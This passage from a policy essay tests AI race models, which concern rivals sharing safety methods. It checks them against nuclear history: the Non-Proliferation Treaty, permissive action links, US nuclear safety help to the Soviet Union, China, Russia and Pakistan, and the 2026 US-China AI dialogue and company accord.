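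The answer is weaker for the 2019 model. In that model, both developers playing Safe is an equilibrium once the risk exceeds 67 percent, because neither developer gains by switching to Unsafe. Both playing Unsafe is also an equilibrium at almost any risk. Between 67 and 78 percent, selection favors the unsafe outcome, but two states that could communicate might settle on the safe one. The population therefore affects the upper limit of the range but not the problem below 67 percent.

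### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example, with civilian nuclear technology as the ordinary knowledge and the bomb as the decisive technology. President Kennedy warned in the early 1960s that many more countries would soon have nuclear weapons. About 40 countries can build them, but only nine have.

The history of the negotiations supports the idea of a bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected that this gave them nothing in return, and several could have built one within a few years. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968 only after it included guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. In the model's terms, these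 countries were laggards that worried the leaders but were still far enough behind to accept a deal.

Stafford and Trager also report less favourable evidence. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping the countries that renounced the bomb, and that it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Sharing is not conditional if a state can get the technology without giving anything up. Studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow suggest that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them.

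Fuhrmann found that countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are less likely to start a weapons program. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some countries to join, but that most major suppliers began to demand nonproliferation commitments only after India's nuclear test in 1974, six years after the treaty's approval. The model's bargain, in which each transfer depends on continued restraint, describes the period after the test better than the six years before it.

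Countries that want a bomb may also be the most eager to ask for civilian nuclear help, so the link between help and weapons programs does not prove that one causes the other. The small number of nuclear states also does not prove that the bargain worked, because alliances and security guarantees gave many countries another reason not to build nuclear weapons.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same treaty as an example of a large, visible gap that made racing pointless, while Stafford and Trager use it as an example of a moderate gap that made a bargain possible. Both may be right about different countries, but a case that can illustrate either gap is weak evidence that the size of the gap decides the outcome.

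### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) dates the agreement to President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next meeting is due by November, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI, because President Trump prefers that name. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

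The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary pact between companies, not states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

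Neither agreement contains conditional sharing. The companies promise to control and audit their own systems, whatever their competitors do, and none has to share safety methods with the others. The two governments promise to talk, but neither offers test methods or technology that it could withhold if the other broke its promise.

The dialogue gives the two states regular meetings where they could begin a small exchange. The incident channel might help each judge how the other's systems behave, but it has the same weakness as the scheduled bargain when discoveries are hidden. A state that hears nothing through the channel cannot tell whether its rival has had no incidents or has kept them quiet.

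## Nuclear safety help between rivals as a test of the models

Nobody can yet test the race models on a case in which a state shared safety methods for military AI with a rival. The closest cases involve nuclear weapons. The United States told the Soviet Union about the coded locks on its weapons during the Cold War, refused to give China and Pakistan the same technology, and worked with Russian and Chinese laboratories on guarding nuclear material.

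### A lock on a warhead

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inert until someone enters the right numbers. It protects against people such as a thief or an officer acting without orders. Feaver (2017) distinguishes PALs from environmental sensing devices, which protect against accidents, such as a dropped bomb. These devices block a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the physical sequence of an intended use, such as spin and a change in altitude.

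The first PALs were simple. On some bombs, a combination lock covered the socket for the plug that armed the weapon. Other bombs and the longer-range missiles had an electromechanical switch that needed a numerical code. Later designs disabled the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock or entered too many wrong codes.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, took a more favourable view in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), pointing out that any level of command could hold the code to the weapon's lock. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, the weapon would be as ready as before, and the lock would still stop a deranged individual. If a distant headquarters held it, the lock would also restrain the unit,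 but the weapon would be useless until the code arrived.

In terms of k = x − cs, the first arrangement adds safety (s) with almost no loss of performance (k). Moving the code up the chain of command adds more safety but reduces readiness somewhat, and readiness is part of performance. Without a PAL, a government could get similar control only by keeping warheads away from the units meant to use them, which would reduce readiness far more. A PAL therefore lowers the cost of safety (c).

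Money was a minor obstacle. Wiesner's widest option covered all American nuclear weapons in or committed to the European theatre, at a cost of about $23 million, with installation complete by August 1964. Kennedy chose it in June 1962. But the United States was slow to install PALs, even though it had invented them. In 1974, during a dispute between two NATO members, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had none.

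### Whether locks led to wider deployment

The American arsenal is one of the few places to look for risk compensation by a government. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for PALs were under way. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that about 500 warheads were in Europe for allied forces when the pause began in January 1961. In spring 1962, after studies of custody and some improvements in protection, the government decided to send about 1,000 more, bringing the total to roughly 1,580 by July.

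If every warhead carried the same risk, the risk per warhead would have had to fall by 68 percent to keep the total from rising. The new locks, the most important safety improvement, could not have contributed to that fall because the government tripled the deployment before installing them. Officials expected to start installing PALs on Jupiter missiles later that summer and on other weapons afterwards.

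This resembles Trammell's developer, who holds back from a dangerous technology but uses it more after coming to believe it is safer. PALs also made wider deployment more attractive to the US military, which came to accept these safety devices partly because they would let it spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them.

The decision also had reasons besides the locks. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told the committee that the United States had to supply the warheads because it had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles, and that the Soviet forces facing those allies had nuclear weapons. Kennedy attached several limits, including a ban on putting two-stage weapons, which are usually more powerful, on aircraft kept ready for immediate takeoff. The pause might have ended even without a plan for PALs.

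At the briefing, Senator Henry Jackson feared that sending the warheads would amount to proliferation and make an agreement with the Soviet Union harder to reach. The record contains no sign that anyone present feared better locks would tempt the government to deploy more weapons.

### Telling the Soviet Union

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described PALs in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He wanted the Soviet Union to hear about them and consider similar controls. The United States was well ahead in the missile race, and the two sides were bitterly hostile. McNaughton explained the idea of a coded lock and the reasons for having one, but he didn't share a design that Soviet engineers could copy.

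Even the idea of a lock could reduce the work a rival had to do on safety, because engineers who know that a lock can work do not have to find out whether it is worth trying. Sharing the idea also revealed little about how American warheads worked. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the case as a precedent for making a competitor safer to protect oneself.

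Soviet leaders probably learned less from the speech about the American lead than about American control over allied forces. An allied pilot in an aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb was a danger to the Soviet Union whatever the United States intended, and a PAL would keep that pilot from using the bomb without American consent. In the signalling example, by contrast, an offer of help changed the receiver's behaviour only by changing its estimate of the sender's lead.

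The timing also fits a government that wanted to hold back details of a problem until it had a solution to discuss. In May, officials had told the committee that more detailed publicity about custody of weapons on alert aircraft would be undesirable until PALs made American custody more effective.

Soviet weapons later had coded locks too, but it is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed to them, or whether the locks changed where Soviet commanders kept their weapons. The most famous case of safety help between enemies therefore provides little evidence about the response that the race models try to predict.

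### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archival documents and interviews to compare American decisions about nuclear safety help for the Soviet Union, China, Russia and Pakistan. In his account, a government can share a simple device by describing it, but engineers usually need to work together to transfer a complex one, because much of the knowledge is practical and hard to write down. Working closely also creates more chances to expose a weapon's design. Ding therefore argues that transfers of complex safety technology depend on scientists who have already built working relationships and trust.

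The history of PALs fits this argument. The 1962 locks were simple enough to explain in a speech. Engineers later built them deep into the weapon, so a full explanation of how to install one would have revealed more about the warhead. RAND also concludes that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

Comparing successful transfers with failed ones is more informative than studying only the successes. But the United States is the giver in all four cases, and the complexity of the locks was not the only thing that changed between them. The law, the level of hostility and the kind of danger that worried officials also changed, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

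### China's request

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that his predecessor Harold Agnew visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s. Chinese specialists asked Agnew for help with permissive action links (PALs), and he passed the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew considered the refusal short-sighted. The legal objection also looks weak, because the treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, and its ban on helping countries build nuclear weapons does not cover such states.

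China had much to gain from help with nuclear safety. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that its engineers had designed the weapons mainly for reliability and relied on strict procedures for safety. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, which means that an accidental detonation at one point in the conventional explosive causes no significant nuclear yield. They also apparently lacked insensitive explosives, which are harder to set off by accident. A state in this position has a high cost of safety because it has to rely on guards and rules for protection that a better design would provide.

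By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If it had, the American refusal changed who gave the help without preventing China from getting it. The race models with only two sides leave out the possibility of help from a third country.

China also worked on making its warheads safer. Its scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements. One test took place during his visit that October. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whom Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that later let China build missiles carrying several warheads each. China said another test, in July 1996, demonstrated insensitive explosives. The test series made Chinese warheads lighter, smaller and safer.

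In the equation k = x − cs, more safety means less performance, but in these tests the two improved together. A rival that has to develop its own safety methods may learn how to build better weapons in the process, and the models leave out this reason to share them. But China wanted smaller warheads anyway, so American help might not have replaced any of the tests.

### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

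After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that weapons, nuclear material or unpaid experts might leave Russia. From 1992, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to reduce these dangers, and a separate exchange on warhead safety and security began in 1994. The scientists mostly shared procedures and general techniques, and kept specific designs secret.

Hecker describes the two sides as peers. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out only 45 or 46. Hostility between Washington and Moscow was also unusually low, and both governments had reason to fear theft by others. Russia's arsenal shrank during these years, so it shows no obvious sign of risk compensation. But arms treaties and a lack of money were already reducing the arsenal, which would have hidden a modest response to safer storage.

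The exchange with China was narrower. In 1994, Hecker proposed work on scientific research, the conversion of defence laboratories to civilian uses, nonproliferation and nuclear weapons safety. His Chinese hosts were particularly interested in weapons safety. The State Department limited the first stage to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, because most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea. In June 1998, the two countries demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

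The programme ended after the Cox Report, the product of a congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found in 1999 that espionage had probably helped China focus its research but had not yet led to visible changes in its deployed forces. The panel also urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts for safety and control. According to Hecker, nobody has proven the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, and the government ignored the panel's advice about contacts.

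When both governments later wanted to resume the exchange, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Models of conditional sharing assume that each side can tell whether the other has done what it agreed to do, but here the two sides could not agree on whether the cooperation had been worthwhile.

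Work with China's civilian institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, it improved physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Hecker reports large improvements in civilian nuclear security. He is less consistent about the weapons sites, writing that he is not sure how much they adopted but also that he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. He helped run the exchanges, so independent inspections would be stronger evidence.

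The exchanges also revealed a lot about the side that was behind. China let five Americans visit its test site in 1990, although it knew that three of them worked in intelligence. When Chinese visitors asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the Energy Department refused. Hecker thinks China mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research, and it later rebuilt its own weapons laboratories along similar lines. An exchange can therefore raise a rival's capability (x) without revealing any weapon design. With this danger in mind, RAND suggests that AI cooperation with China should start with risk-management procedures and incident reporting.

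Official cooperation has since broken down again. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, attributes this to competition between the two countries. It reports that experts from both sides still met near Beijing in July 2026.

### The debate over Pakistan

Some American officers argued in the 1990s that Washington should stop refusing to help new nuclear states make their arsenals safer. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, a study by Frketic, Moffett and colleagues for the US Army War College, set out a strategy for such help but called it challenging. The objection was that helping might reward a country for building the bomb and encourage others to follow.

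The question became urgent after the attacks of September 2001, when American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The United States did not share PALs. American officials cited legal limits, which were a stronger objection than in China's case because the treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. They also worried about revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable Pakistan's weapons.

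Risk compensation is easiest to imagine in Pakistan's case. Outside experts widely believed that Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, a crude but effective safety measure that greatly reduces readiness. A reliable lock such as a PAL could have made the country more willing to keep complete weapons ready to fire, and some American analysts opposed sharing PALs for this reason.

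Pakistan says it developed its own coded locks. It also built more warheads, and in 2011 it tested a short-range missile for battlefield use. These developments fit the analysts' fear, but Pakistan's rivalry with India, whose conventional forces are much larger, could also explain them. The United States was not racing Pakistan, so its help was closer to a subsidy from a third party than to help between rivals.

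### The cases beside the predictions

| Recipient | Position | Hostility towards the United States | Help received | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962 | Behind | High | The idea of PALs | Its own locks, with an unclear American influence |
| China, early 1980s | Far behind | Fairly low | None on PALs | Possible Russian help, then safer and smaller warheads |
| Russia, 1990s | Roughly level in weapons knowledge | Low | Methods for storing and guarding weapons and material | A smaller arsenal, for other reasons |
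| China, 1990s and 2000s | Far behind | Moderate | Methods for guarding material | Better civilian security |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Far behind, but racing India | Fairly low | Equipment for guarding weapons | Its own locks and a larger arsenal |

The Soviet case is consistent with the prediction that safety help works best for a hostile rival that already deploys dangerous systems. Soviet weapons were in service before McNaughton's speech, so a lock was more likely to reduce an existing danger than to create a new one. But the American warheads sent to Europe are a reason for caution, because a state with an arsenal in service can still respond to better safety by building more weapons, moving them closer to the front or keeping them on higher alert.

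Enmity is also hard to measure in these cases. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter political enemies, but their enmity would be low as the models define it if they feared nuclear war far more than defeat. A safety improvement could then have made them less careful. The same case could therefore count for or against a prediction, depending on how one measures enmity.

The models also assume that states neglect safety in order to win. Hecker instead attributes poor safety and security at Chinese nuclear sites to isolation and a lack of expertise. His Chinese colleagues at first thought nuclear terrorism was a problem for other countries, and it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. This help made the recipient more cautious by correcting its estimate of the danger, as a test can do for the developer in Trammell's model.

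None of the cases tests the prediction that helping a laggard makes a close, decisive race more dangerous. Every recipient already had the bomb, and none could expect a better warhead to give it a final victory over the United States. A state still deciding whether to field its first autonomous weapons is in a different position.

The absence of a nuclear disaster is also only weak evidence that safety help worked. If help halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would be 86 percent with the help and 74 percent without it. Records of where a state kept its warheads and how quickly it could fire them, before and after it adopted locks, would be more informative, but most of those records are still secret for the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan.
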